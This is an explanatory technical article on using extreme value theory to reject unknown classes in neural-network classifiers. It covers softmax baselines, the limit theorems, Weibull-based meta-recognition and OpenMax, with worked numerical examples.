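# Extreme value theory for rejecting unknown classes with neural network activations

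## Unknown classes, activations and the statistics of extremes

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An ordinary neural-network classifier only sorts. If it is trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses, it will assign one of those three labels to any picture, including a picture of a bicycle. Some methods add rejection by using extreme value theory (EVT), the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values of a sample. They take a number that the network produces for each input, such as a score or a distance from the training examples, and fit a distribution to its most extreme values. The fitted distribution then indicates how unusual a new input would be if it came from a known class.

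An unknown class is one that had no examples in the training phase. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, note that such classes occur because new ones arise after training or because some were too rare to be included in the training set. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain that classifiers mislabel these inputs because they divide the whole input space among the known classes, so even a region far from any training data gets a known label. A classifier that measures confidence by distance from the boundary between classes assigns the wrong label with more confidence the further an unknown input lies from that boundary.

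An open-set system therefore needs two outputs, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write as a set of probabilities over the known classes and a separate score for whether the input belongs to any of them. EVT methods are one way to produce that score. Much simpler methods also exist, and they are the baseline for comparison.

### Logits, softmax and two baselines

The last layer of a typical classifier is linear. Everything before it turns an input $x$ into a vector of activations $\Phi(x)$, the deep features. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_j$ for each known class and multiplies it with the features, usually adding a constant, to give a raw score $z_j$ for that class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

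$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the bicycle picture gives logits of 2 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the network classifies the bicycle as a cat with 94% confidence. A picture of a real cat with logits of 5, 2 and 1 would get the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the second set is the first with 3 added to each. If all three logits were −10, each class would still get a probability of one third. The three probabilities must add up to one, so the largest is always at least a third, and no combination of logits can mean "none of these".

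Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attribute this to the softmax's exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. But they also found that the top probability still tends to be lower for strange inputs than for correctly classified familiar ones, so it can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is useless as a measure of confidence. The standard baseline, the softmax threshold, uses this ranking to reject an input when its largest softmax probability is below a cut-off.

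The second baseline, the maximum logit score, skips softmax and rejects an input when its largest logit, $\max_j z_j$, is below a cut-off. In the toy example, a cut-off of 3 keeps the cat and rejects the bicycle, which no softmax threshold could do, but the example was constructed to give this result. To investigate whether real unknown inputs get lower logits, Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At the start of training, the features of all images had about the same length. As training went on, the features of known classes grew much longer than those of the four held-out classes.

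Vaze and colleagues explain feature length through the training loss. When the network classifies an example correctly, longer features widen the gap between the right logit and the rest, which lowers the loss. A hard example is one the network may get wrong, and long features raise the loss further if it does, so training pulls such examples towards the origin. Images from unknown classes presumably end up there too. They also say that softmax cancels this information about length, which is slightly too strong. Softmax cancels a constant added to all logits but only compresses the effect of multiplying them. If features double in length and the logits go from 5, 2 and 1 to 10, 4 and 2, the maximum logit doubles while the top probability rises only from 0.94 to 0.997.

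Neither baseline specifies where to put the cut-off. Mahdavi and Carvalho regard this as the critical part of any threshold method, since a strict cut-off also rejects unusual members of the known classes. The usual way to choose a cut-off is cross-validation, which tries values on held-out training data. Vignotto and Engelke note that this is usually not available here, because the training data contain no unknown inputs. One can still use held-out known examples to set the share of known inputs that the system wrongly rejects, but one can only guess the share of unknown inputs it wrongly accepts until the system is tested.

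### Scoring a rejection method

Three measures recur in the experiments. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random known input is scored as more familiar than a random unknown one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of a system's positive decisions that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of actual positives that it finds. CCR at a given FPR (correct classification rate at a false positive rate) is the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly when the cut-off is set to accept a fixed share of unknown inputs, such as 1%.

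AUROC, the F-measure and the correct classification rate (CCR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) can rank the same methods differently. AUROC needs no cut-off, but it doesn't measure whether accepted inputs get the correct label. The F-measure depends on one cut-off and changes with the proportion of unknown inputs in the test set. CCR at a fixed FPR accounts for both labels and rejections, but only at one cut-off.

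The softmax threshold achieved respectable AUROCs from the start. The digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel, despite its 91% confidence in noise, separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. A CIFAR-10 network separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was lower, at 0.75, for the subtler difference between text from 15 known online newsgroups and text from 5 unknown ones.

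A baseline's performance also depends on how long its network is trained. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, most papers had reported an AUROC of 0.577 for the softmax threshold. Vaze and colleagues traced that figure to networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. With 100 passes they got 0.689, and switching to the maximum logit score gave 0.696. On a summary measure that also counts correct labels, the order reversed, with 51.4% for softmax and 50.7% for logits. Differences this small are weak evidence about which baseline is better, but they show that the choice of measure can change the ranking when results are close. If an EVT method beats an undertrained baseline by ten points, the whole gain may disappear when the baseline is trained for longer.

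### The two limit theorems

A threshold on a raw score needs no statistics at all, so why fit a distribution, and why only to the tail?

Suppose we have 1,000 training images of cats, each with a distance from the centre of the cat class, and a new image whose distance is larger than almost all of these. The several hundred distances near the middle of the range are hardly relevant to whether the new image is plausibly a cat. If we fit a normal curve to all 1,000 distances, the middle determines its mean and spread, and the probability far out in the tail then depends on the assumption of normality. Counting how many training distances exceed the new one doesn't help past the edge of the data, because the count is zero whether the new distance is just beyond the largest or three times as large. Extreme value theory supplies candidate curves that fit the outermost distances and continue sensibly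 beyond them, without requiring anyone to know the distribution of the rest.

Extreme value theory relies on a result that resembles the central limit theorem. The average of many independent values tends towards a normal distribution almost regardless of where the values come from, and the maximum similarly tends towards one of a few distributions. Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* that Leonard Tippett came to the subject after noticing, while working for the British cotton industry's research association, that the weakest fibres set the strength of a thread. Tippett and the statistician R. A. Fisher derived the possible limits in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko completed the theory in 1943.

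The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest value $M_n$ of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. As $n$ grows, $M_n$ drifts towards the top of the range, so one has to shift and rescale it to see any shape. If there are constants $a_n$ and $b_n > 0$ such that $(M_n - a_n)/b_n$ settles down to a non-degenerate limit (one that does not pile up on a single point), then that limit is a generalized extreme value distribution (GEV). Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How Long Should a Block Be?*, give it as

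$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

wherever the square bracket is positive, with $G(z) = \exp\{-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma}\}$ for $\xi = 0$. The location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma > 0$ only move and stretch the curve. The shape parameter $\xi$ governs the tail, and its sign separates three types. The examples in the table come from *Posted Pricing and Competition in Large Markets* (2025), a paper on pricing that uses the same theorem.

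| Shape | Type of limit | Upper tail of the single values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi > 0$ | Fréchet | heavy, thins out like a power | Pareto |
| $\xi = 0$ | Gumbel | thins out faster than any power | exponential |
| $\xi < 0$ | reversed Weibull | stops at a finite largest value | uniform |

The uniform case is easy to check by hand. For 100 independent, uniform draws between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them are below 0.99 is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$. The limit law gives $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$.

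The second theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, is about every value above a high threshold $u$ instead of the single largest. Under the same mild conditions, the amount $x$ by which a value overshoots $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). In the notation of Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, it reads

$$H(x) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad x > 0,$$

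again where the bracket is positive, and $H(x) = 1 - e^{-x/\sigma_u}$ when $\xi = 0$. The shape $\xi$ is the same number as in the GEV, and the scale follows from the GEV's parameters as $\sigma_u = \sigma + \xi(u-\mu)$. With a negative $\xi$ no value can overshoot by more than $-\sigma_u/\xi$. For uniform numbers above 0.9, $\xi$ is −1 and $\sigma_u$ is 0.1, so the overshoot stops at 0.1, as it should.

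The theorem that applies depends on how the extreme values were collected. Fitting a GEV requires many maxima, each from a separate batch of data. The 20 largest values of a single sample are exceedances, and the matching distribution is the GPD. Some open-set methods do not make this distinction.

Both theorems require independent draws from the same distribution. Extensions cover time series in which the dependence between extremes dies away, but Sagar and colleagues warn that for independent draws from differing distributions, the limit need not be one of the three types. The limit must also exist. The first theorem only lists the possible limits if there is one, and some distributions have none. Distances between network activations are not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions.

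Sample size also matters, because the theorems describe what happens as $n$ or $u$ goes to its limit, and convergence can be very slow. The maximum of normal values has a Gumbel limit, $\xi = 0$, yet in practice a GPD fit to normal data gives a negative $\xi$. Applying the limit too early can also distort predictions. When Belzile and Davison fitted a GEV directly to 921 daily wind speeds from a weather station in Southern California, treating each day as its own batch, the fit predicted 50-year gusts far above the observed record of 92 miles per hour. Fits to maxima over longer stretches of days gave more moderate values that were consistent with one another.

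With exceedances, the same tension applies to the tail size, the number of extreme values used in the fit. If the tail is too large, ordinary values distort the curve, and if it is too small, the estimates become erratic. Belzile and Davison, who review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold, say the tail should make up a shrinking fraction of the sample as the sample grows, which rules out a fixed share such as the top 5%. They also recommend that it contain at least 20 or so values. Both recommendations are hard to follow for a class with a few hundred training images, since 20 values out of 200 is already a tenth of the data.

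### Minima and the Weibull distribution

Most open-set methods use a Weibull distribution, which arises as a limit for minima. The smallest of a set of numbers is the negative of the largest of their negatives, so the theorem for maxima also covers minima. Distances cannot be negative, so their negatives are at most zero. This upper bound rules out the Fréchet type and suggests the reversed Weibull. Changing the sign back gives the ordinary Weibull, which the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, describes as the limit for the rescaled minimum of independent, identically distributed variables.

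A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the chance that a single distance is below a small value $x$ is about $c x^k$, for some positive $c$ and $k$. The smallest of $n$ independent distances exceeds $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability

$$(1 - c x^k)^n \approx e^{-n c x^k}.$$

This is a Weibull tail with shape $k$. A lower bound alone does not guarantee this result, because the probability must also shrink like a power of $x$ near the bound. If it vanishes faster than any power, as $e^{-1/x}$ does, the limit is Gumbel despite the bound. The relevant bound is the smallest value the distances can approach. If two classes never come closer than 4 units to each other, that bound is 4, not 0.

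None of this applies to the largest distances. They could have a Weibull-type limit only if distances had an upper bound, and the limit would then be the reversed Weibull.

With the lower bound at zero, the Weibull distribution function is

$$F(x) = 1 - e^{-(x/\lambda)^k}, \qquad x \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the scale and $k$ the shape. (NIST's *Weibull Distribution*, a page in the online handbook of the US standards institute, adds a location parameter for bounds other than zero.) The scale stretches the curve: whatever the shape, 63% of the probability lies below $\lambda$. The shape sets how tightly values cluster. At $k = 1$ the distribution is the exponential, below 1 the density piles up near zero, and as $k$ rises the values bunch ever more closely around $\lambda$.

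With a scale of 10 and a shape of 2, $F(5) = 0.22$, $F(12) = 0.76$ and $F(20) = 0.98$. With the same scale and a shape of 5, the values are 0.03, 0.92 and practically 1. An input at distance 12 is thus unremarkable under the first fit and fairly extreme under the second. The main advantage of a fitted tail over a raw cut-off is that it puts distances on a common scale between 0 and 1, even though classes differ in how widely their members scatter.

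$F(20) = 0.98$ means that 98% of values drawn from the fitted distribution would fall below 20. It does not mean that the input has a 98% probability of being unknown. Calculating that probability would require knowing how common unknown inputs are and what distances they produce, and the training data contain neither. Because $F$ increases with $x$, applying one Weibull curve to every input also leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. An EVT method can beat a plain threshold on AUROC only if its fits differ between classes or inputs, or if it combines the fitted values with something else.

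## Predicting recognition failures from the top scores of one query

Fitting Weibull distributions to recognition scores comes largely from biometrics, where a system compares a query, such as a photograph of a face, with a gallery of enrolled people. The system gives each enrolled person a similarity score and returns the person with the highest score. In *Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) asked whether one can tell from the scores alone that this answer is wrong. They named the task after metacognition, the psychologists' term for knowing about knowing.

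Image quality, the obvious predictor of failure at the time, can be unreliable. Scheirer and colleagues cite a face-recognition evaluation in which out-of-focus images produced better match scores. A fixed cut-off on the top score is also unreliable, because the same score can be strong evidence of a match for one query and weak evidence for another.

Suppose the gallery holds one image each of 517 people. A query then produces 517 scores, of which at most one compares the query with the right person. Nobody can estimate a distribution from a single match score, and pooling match scores from many queries would require them all to follow one distribution, which Scheirer and colleagues consider dubious. Non-match scores are plentiful, with 516 or 517 from this query alone. The method therefore models only the non-matches and tests whether the top score is too high to be one of them. If the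 person is not in the gallery, every score is a non-match, so the same test could also reject unknown people.

### The algorithm on two made-up queries

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the scores and keep the $n$ largest, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_n$.
2. Set $s_1$ aside and fit a Weibull distribution $F$ to $s_2, \dots, s_n$.
3. Predict that the recognizer is right if $F(s_1)$ exceeds a cut-off $\delta$, and that it is wrong otherwise.

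Leaving $s_1$ out of the fit keeps a true match from distorting the model of the non-matches. If $s_1$ is a non-match, leaving it out makes the fitted curve somewhat too narrow, but Scheirer and colleagues prefer this to a curve that is too broad.

The table shows two invented queries with the same top score, each with a maximum-likelihood Weibull fit to its next five scores. Real fits use dozens of scores.

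| Query | Top score | Next five scores | Scale | Shape | $F(56)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 50, 48, 46, 45, 44 | 47.7 | 22.5 | above $1 - 10^{-15}$ |
| B | 56 | 55, 52, 49, 46, 43 | 51.0 | 13.1 | 0.97 |

Scheirer and colleagues say that $\delta = 1 - 10^{-8}$ often works well. With this cut-off, the algorithm predicts that the answer to query A is right and the answer to query B is wrong. No single threshold on the top score could separate the two. The top score had to reach about 54 for query A to pass, but about 64 for query B.

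The cut-off is stricter than in many statistical tests, where a value of 0.97 would count as an outlier, because the top score is by construction the largest of $n$ values. If all $n$ are non-matches and the fitted curve is exactly right, the largest stays below the cut-off with probability $\delta^n$. With $n = 75$ and $\delta = 0.95$, that is about 0.02, so the algorithm would wrongly predict success for 98% of failed searches. A cut-off of about 0.9986 would reduce this to 10%. A far stricter cut-off works well in practice, which suggests that the fitted curves fall off too quickly above the data, and that $F(s_1)$ is more useful for ranking answers than as a literal probability.

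Predicting whether the answer is right requires checking where the top score falls relative to its own query's fitted curve, because the curve alone is not enough. Scheirer and colleagues plotted the fits for six fingerprint queries, and the curve for the one failure did not stand out by shape or position.

### The portfolio argument

Scheirer and colleagues warn against justifying the Weibull only on the grounds that the top scores lie in a tail. The top $n$ values of a sample still come from the distribution that was sampled, and selecting them does not make them extremes in the sense of the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem.

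In their justification, Scheirer and colleagues divide the gallery into many "portfolios" (a term borrowed from finance), each an independent subset of the enrolled people. The best score in each portfolio is a maximum over a batch, so if the portfolios are large enough, these maxima approximately follow a GEV distribution. The highest scores in the whole gallery are then the best of the portfolio maxima. They conclude that the limit is a reversed Weibull for maxima and an ordinary Weibull for minima, since most recognizers produce scores with both an upper and a lower bound.

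This argument has a gap because the top scores and the portfolio maxima are different sets. If one deals 517 scores at random into 75 portfolios of about seven, roughly a third of the portfolios get none of the top 75 scores. Others get several, but only the best of these is a maximum. One could use many more portfolios than top scores, but the top scores would then be the upper tail of the portfolio maxima, which is the situation the paper itself warns about. EVT can still justify a model of the top scores, but that model is the GPD, not the Weibull that the algorithm fits.

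The scores of one query also may not be independent and identically distributed, because they compare it with different people, some of whom resemble it more than others. Scheirer and colleagues relax this assumption to exchangeability, which means that shuffling the scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They cite a 1962 paper by the statistician S. Berman for the result that the limiting distribution for exchangeable variables is at most a mixture of extreme value distributions. They add that, under a further mild condition on convergence, the limit is the same distribution as in the independent case.

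Exchangeability is plausible if the gallery is a random selection of people. It helps less if the limit is a mixture, because a mixture of Weibulls is generally not a Weibull, so a single fitted Weibull may miss the mixture's tail. Scheirer and colleagues also illustrate exchangeability with later scores that do not depend on earlier ones, but this is independence, which is a stronger condition.

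### Tests on biometric and image scores

The experiments used scores from existing recognizers. The scores for two of the face algorithms and the fingerprint algorithm came from BSSR1, a set of biometric scores published by NIST. A third face algorithm ran on FERET, a standard collection of face photographs. The object test used SIFT, a method that describes small patches of an image, to match photographs of objects under changing light. In the retrieval test, four methods searched a photo collection for similar images.

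| Scores | Right top answers | Wrong top answers |
|---|---|---|
| BSSR1, face algorithm C | 462 | 55 |
| BSSR1, face algorithm G | 436 | 81 |
| BSSR1, left index finger | 448 | 69 |
| BSSR1, right index finger | 481 | 36 |
| FERET faces | 935 | 269 |
| SIFT object matching | 227 | 273 |
| Image retrieval, four methods | 1,116 to 1,360 | 264 to 508 |

Scheirer and colleagues measured two error rates: the share of wrong answers for which the method predicts success, and the share of right answers for which it predicts failure. Raising $\delta$ lowers the first rate and raises the second. The equal error rate is the value at which the two are equal.

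On FERET the equal error rate was roughly 10% for the Weibull method and 20% for a plain threshold on the top score. At those rates, the Weibull method accepted about 27 of the 269 wrong answers and the threshold about 54. A third method, T-norm, subtracts the mean of a query's non-match scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. It did better than the plain threshold but worse than the Weibull method along the whole error curve. Part of the gain therefore comes from comparing the top score with the query's other scores, which does not require EVT.

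This is good evidence for one face algorithm, although the 10% was for the best tail size. For the other data sets, Scheirer and colleagues plotted error curves for the Weibull method but not for a plain threshold. The curves show that the method also works on fingerprints, objects and image retrieval, but not that it beats a threshold there. Some of the curves are also based on few failures. The right index finger had only 36 wrong answers, so a single query changes the first error rate by almost three percentage points. The paper also reports no separate results for queries from people missing from the gallery, which would have tested open-set recognition directly.

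### Why the GEV did worse

Scheirer and colleagues compared fits of three distributions on the two BSSR1 face algorithms. The Weibull and the reversed Weibull performed similarly, and both clearly outperformed the GEV. They argue that the Weibull is the right member of the family because the scores are bounded. Boundedness cannot be the whole explanation, since the GEV includes the reversed Weibull as the case $\xi < 0$ and could have reproduced it.

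A wider family always fits the observed scores at least as well when both fits maximize the likelihood. But the test evaluates the curve at $s_1$, beyond the scores used in the fit, where a small error in the shape parameter $\xi$ has a large effect. If the estimate of $\xi$ is positive by chance, the fitted tail becomes heavy and a true match no longer looks like an outlier. If the estimate is too negative, the curve ends just above $s_2$, and every top score beyond that end gets exactly $F(s_1) = 1$, so the method cannot rank these answers against each other.

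Such errors are likely with a few dozen scores. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports simulations with samples of 20 to 50 values drawn from a true GEV. Maximum-likelihood estimates of $\xi$ were biased even though the model was correct, and the median error barely changed as the samples grew. Part of the difficulty is that the distribution's endpoint depends on the parameters, so the standard conditions of likelihood theory do not hold, as Zhang and Shaby (2020) point out in *Uniqueness and global optimality of the maximum likelihood estimator*. *Elemental estimators for the Generalized Extreme Value tail* (2013) notes that for any data set some parameter values make the likelihood arbitrarily large. When $\xi < -1$, the density is infinite at the upper endpoint, which can be moved arbitrarily close to the largest observation. The same paper found irregular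 estimates even with 31 values.

Estimation error is therefore a plausible explanation, though Scheirer and colleagues did not test it. Their comparison also covers only two face recognition algorithms, both applied to the same 517 people.

### Simpler and learned alternatives

A later experiment in image matching suggests that one parameter may be enough, rather than the Weibull's two. Fragoso and Turk (2013), in *SWIGS*, matched about 2,000 points per image between photographs of the same scene that differed in viewpoint, scale, blur, lighting or compression. The scores were distances, so the best match had the lowest score. The usual test for a correct match, Lowe's ratio, accepts the match if the smallest distance is below 0.8 times the second smallest.

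With SIFT descriptions of the points, the Weibull method reached an F-measure of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for Lowe's ratio. With SURF descriptions, the figures were 0.72 and 0.73. On SIFT, the Weibull method found more of the correct matches (90% against 76%), but it also accepted 21% of the incorrect ones, three times the share for Lowe's ratio. Its cut-off was hard to set because only values between 0.9 and 1 made a difference. Fragoso and Turk note that in scenes with repeated textures, the scores used to fit the non-match tail can include correct matches, which make the model less accurate.

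They got better results, 0.80 on SIFT and 0.75 on SURF, by replacing the Weibull with a Rayleigh distribution, which is a Weibull with its shape fixed at 2. The confidence in the best match becomes

$$R(s_1) = \exp\left(-\frac{s_1^2}{m}\right), \qquad m = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} s_j^2.$$

This depends only on the ratio of $s_1$ to $\sqrt{m}$, a kind of average of the next distances. With the cut-off of 0.6, a match is accepted when the smallest distance is below about 0.71 times that average. The most accurate method in the experiment is algebraically a version of Lowe's ratio that uses about nine further distances instead of one, so its success gives little support to extreme value theory.

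In *Learning for Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2012), a team that included three of the four researchers behind the Weibull test, trained a machine-learning predictor on features computed from the top scores. It was more accurate than the Weibull test in all their assessments, but the Weibull test has the advantage of needing no training examples of successes and failures.

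Changes in image quality can also cause problems for score-based methods. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, calibrated a fixed threshold on good photographs and applied it to degraded ones. Under severe degradation, the threshold identified fewer than 2% of enrolled people as enrolled. They did not test meta-recognition, which might do better because it refits the curve for each query, but they caution that its distributional assumptions may fail in deployment. Their alternative uses no score threshold. Ten independently trained networks search the gallery, and the query counts as enrolled only if all ten return the same person. On degraded photographs, this was about as accurate as a threshold re-tuned for every condition, which would not be possible in a real system.

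### Combining recognizers with the w-score

The same Weibull fit can also put several recognizers on a common scale. *Robust Fusion* (Scheirer, 2010) introduced the w-score to do this. The method fits a Weibull to each recognizer's top scores for the query, leaving out the first, then replaces every score $s$ with $F(s)$ and adds up the results for each enrolled person. Like meta-recognition, it doesn't assume a distribution for the match scores or for the bulk of the non-match scores.

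Suppose the scores of query A come from a face recognizer, and those of query B, multiplied by ten, come from a fingerprint recognizer examining the same person. Enrolled person P scores 56 on the face and 520 on the fingerprint, while enrolled person Q scores 44 and 560. Adding the raw scores ranks Q first, by 604 to 576, because fingerprint scores are larger numbers. The w-scores are 1.00 and 0.73 for P, and 0.15 and 0.97 for Q, so adding them ranks P first, by 1.73 to 1.12. Other normalizations would also remove the difference in scale. The w-score is particularly useful because it is robust when one recognizer fails, since a top score that barely exceeds its competitors gets a w-score only slightly higher than theirs.

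One can also use the fit to choose a recognizer instead of adding scores. *A Study on Wrist Identification for Forensic Investigation* (2019) applied the Weibull test to four versions of a wrist-matching system and selected the one most likely to be right for each image. In *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026) take the non-match scores above the 90th percentile for each enrolled person and use only their mean and standard deviation to put that person's scores on a common scale. They cite the EVT literature as the reason for looking at the tail, but do not fit an extreme value distribution to it.

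### From one query to the training set

The original algorithm is poorly suited to neural-network classifiers. A network with ten classes gives only ten scores per query, too few to fit a tail. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, which introduced OpenMax, Bendale and Boult (2015) also object that the softmax rescaling makes an extreme value fit to the final probabilities meaningless. They add that some artificial images score very high for a class they look nothing like, so a high score does not guarantee that an input is close to the training data.

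Bendale and Boult therefore moved the fit from the scores of one query to the training set. For each class, they average the activation vectors of the correctly classified training examples and fit a Weibull to the largest distances between these examples and the average. They do this before any query arrives. The fit describes members of the class instead of non-matches, so an outlier has the opposite meaning. In meta-recognition, a top score that stands out from the non-matches indicates a correct answer, while in OpenMax an input unusually far from the class average probably does not belong to the class.

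## How OpenMax computes an unknown-class probability

OpenMax replaces the softmax function at the end of a trained network and requires no retraining. For $N$ known classes, it outputs $N+1$ probabilities, the extra one for "unknown". At test time, OpenMax uses the Weibull curves of the known classes to lower the logits of classes whose average is far from the new input, and adds the amount removed to the unknown class's logit.

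In the original paper, the activation vector is the vector of logits. Bendale and Boult treat it as a pattern that shows which classes are related, rather than as independent scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for hammerheads, other sharks, whales and large fish, but hardly raises those for birds or baseballs. Using this pattern is meant to help against "fooling" images, which are optimized to score high for a class that people don't see in them. The optimization raises one logit without adjusting the related ones, so the vector ends up far from the usual pattern. In two of Bendale and Boult's illustrations, softmax gives fooling images probabilities of 1.00 and 0.98 for the target class, while OpenMax gives both 0.00.

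### Calibration on the training set

The calibration does the following for each known class $j$:

1. Take the activation vectors of the training examples of class $j$ that the network classifies correctly.
2. Average them to get the mean activation vector (MAV), $\mu_j$.
3. Compute the distance of each of these examples from $\mu_j$.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the $\eta$ largest distances, and store its scale $\lambda_j$, its shape $\kappa_j$ and a shift $\tau_j$.

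Bendale and Boult used AlexNet, an image classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their version of it looks at ten crops of each image and produces 1,000 logits for each crop. They computed a separate mean and a separate fit for every class and crop, which makes 10,000 of each. The documentation of Bendale and Boult's code describes one class with 1,300 training images, of which the network classified 1,224 correctly. The fit used the 20 that were farthest from the mean. (The results depend on this number, as a later section discusses.)

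Bendale and Boult call a single average per class a first approximation that several centres per class could improve on. They hope one is enough because a good network should respond similarly to different views of an object. For example, a shark with open jaws looks unlike a shark seen from the side, but both should raise the logits of roughly the same related classes.

Each class needs its own curve because logit vectors scatter much more widely for some classes than for others. Rejecting every input beyond a fixed distance from the nearest mean had worked in earlier research, where features were trained to put all classes on a common scale. One could still set a cut-off on the curve's value, but Bendale and Boult object that the right cut-off depends on the unknown inputs, and they prefer a gradual adjustment.

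The fitted curve $F_j$ describes only the tail. If it was fitted to the 20 largest of 1,224 distances, a value of 0.5 means that an input is about as far out as the tenth-farthest training example, so fewer than 1% are farther. An input at a typical distance gets a value near zero. As in meta-recognition, the limit theorems imply a generalized Pareto distribution here, not a Weibull.

Another problem is that the distances come from images the network was trained on. AlexNet correctly classified 94% of the training images in the class described above, but only about 57% of new images across all classes. New members of a class may therefore lie farther from the mean than the training images do, which would make OpenMax reject too many of them.

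### Revising the logits of a new input

Let $v_1, \dots, v_N$ be the logits of a new input and $d_j$ the distance of its activation vector from $\mu_j$. OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the $\alpha$ highest. Each of these loses a share of its logit equal to a rank weight $r_j$ times the Weibull probability:

$$\hat v_j = v_j\,\bigl(1 - r_j F_j(d_j)\bigr), \qquad F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right\},$$

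with $F_j(d) = 0$ for $d \le \tau_j$. The rank weight is 1 for the highest class and falls in equal steps to $1/\alpha$ for the last of the $\alpha$ classes. All other classes keep their logits. The unknown class gets everything that the others lost,

$$\hat v_0 = \sum_j v_j\, r_j F_j(d_j),$$

so the sum of the logits stays the same. A softmax over the $N+1$ revised values then gives the probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown class has the largest probability, or if the largest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

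The second condition is an ordinary threshold on confidence. Bendale and Boult keep it because some unknown inputs, such as a fish related to a known one or an object that is very small in the picture, produce activation vectors that are fairly close to the mean for a known class but have low values overall. In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities over the ten crops before applying either condition.

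The rank weights do not come from extreme value theory, and Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) call them a heuristic in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*. Bendale and Boult expect the distances to be informative only for the few highest-ranked classes. The best value of $\alpha$ on ImageNet was 10. According to Bendale and Boult, larger values made almost no difference, probably because the logits of lower-ranked classes are so small.

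Bendale and Boult propose choosing $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ by a grid search that maximizes the F-measure on training images and a sample of images from outside the known classes. The Weibull fits need only images from the known classes.

### A worked example

Suppose a network that knows cats, dogs and horses receives a picture of a fox and gives logits of 10, 4 and 1. The fox lies in the middle of the cats' tail, with a Weibull probability of 0.5, and farther out for dogs (0.9) and horses (0.95). With $\alpha = 3$, OpenMax computes the following:

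| Class | Logit | $F_j(d_j)$ | Rank weight | Share removed | Revised logit | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.997 | 0.062 |
| Dog | 4 | 0.90 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Horse | 1 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Unknown | | | | | 7.72 | | 0.935 |

The unknown logit is the sum of the 5, 2.4 and 0.32 removed from the three classes' logits. Softmax gives the fox a 99.7% probability of being a cat, while OpenMax rejects it, giving the unknown class a probability of about 0.94.

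Like the Weibull values that go into it, the 0.94 is not a calibrated probability, so one shouldn't expect 94% of inputs with this output to be unknown. The output is also extremely sensitive to the Weibull probability of the top class. If that probability were 0.4 instead of 0.5, with everything else the same, the probability of "unknown" would be 0.67, and at 0.3 it would be 0.22. The unknown class gains whatever the cat class loses, so with a top logit of 10, each increase of 0.1 shifts the difference between their logits by 2 in favor of "unknown", and softmax exponentiates that difference. In a network with large logits, OpenMax therefore behaves almost like a hard cut-off on $F_j$.

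Halving every logit in the network would also halve all the distances and leave the Weibull probabilities unchanged, but the fox's probability of being unknown would fall from 0.94 to 0.75. OpenMax inherits this weakness from softmax, whose probabilities also change when the logits are rescaled.

OpenMax can reject inputs from known classes too. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax classified correctly with a probability of 0.9991 but OpenMax rejected. OpenMax can also make errors on unknown inputs worse. Softmax gave a subway train, which was not among the known classes, a probability of 0.52 of being a streetcar, and OpenMax raised this to 0.64. This can happen when an input is close to the mean of the top class but far from the means of its competitors, because most of the activation OpenMax removes then comes from the competitors.

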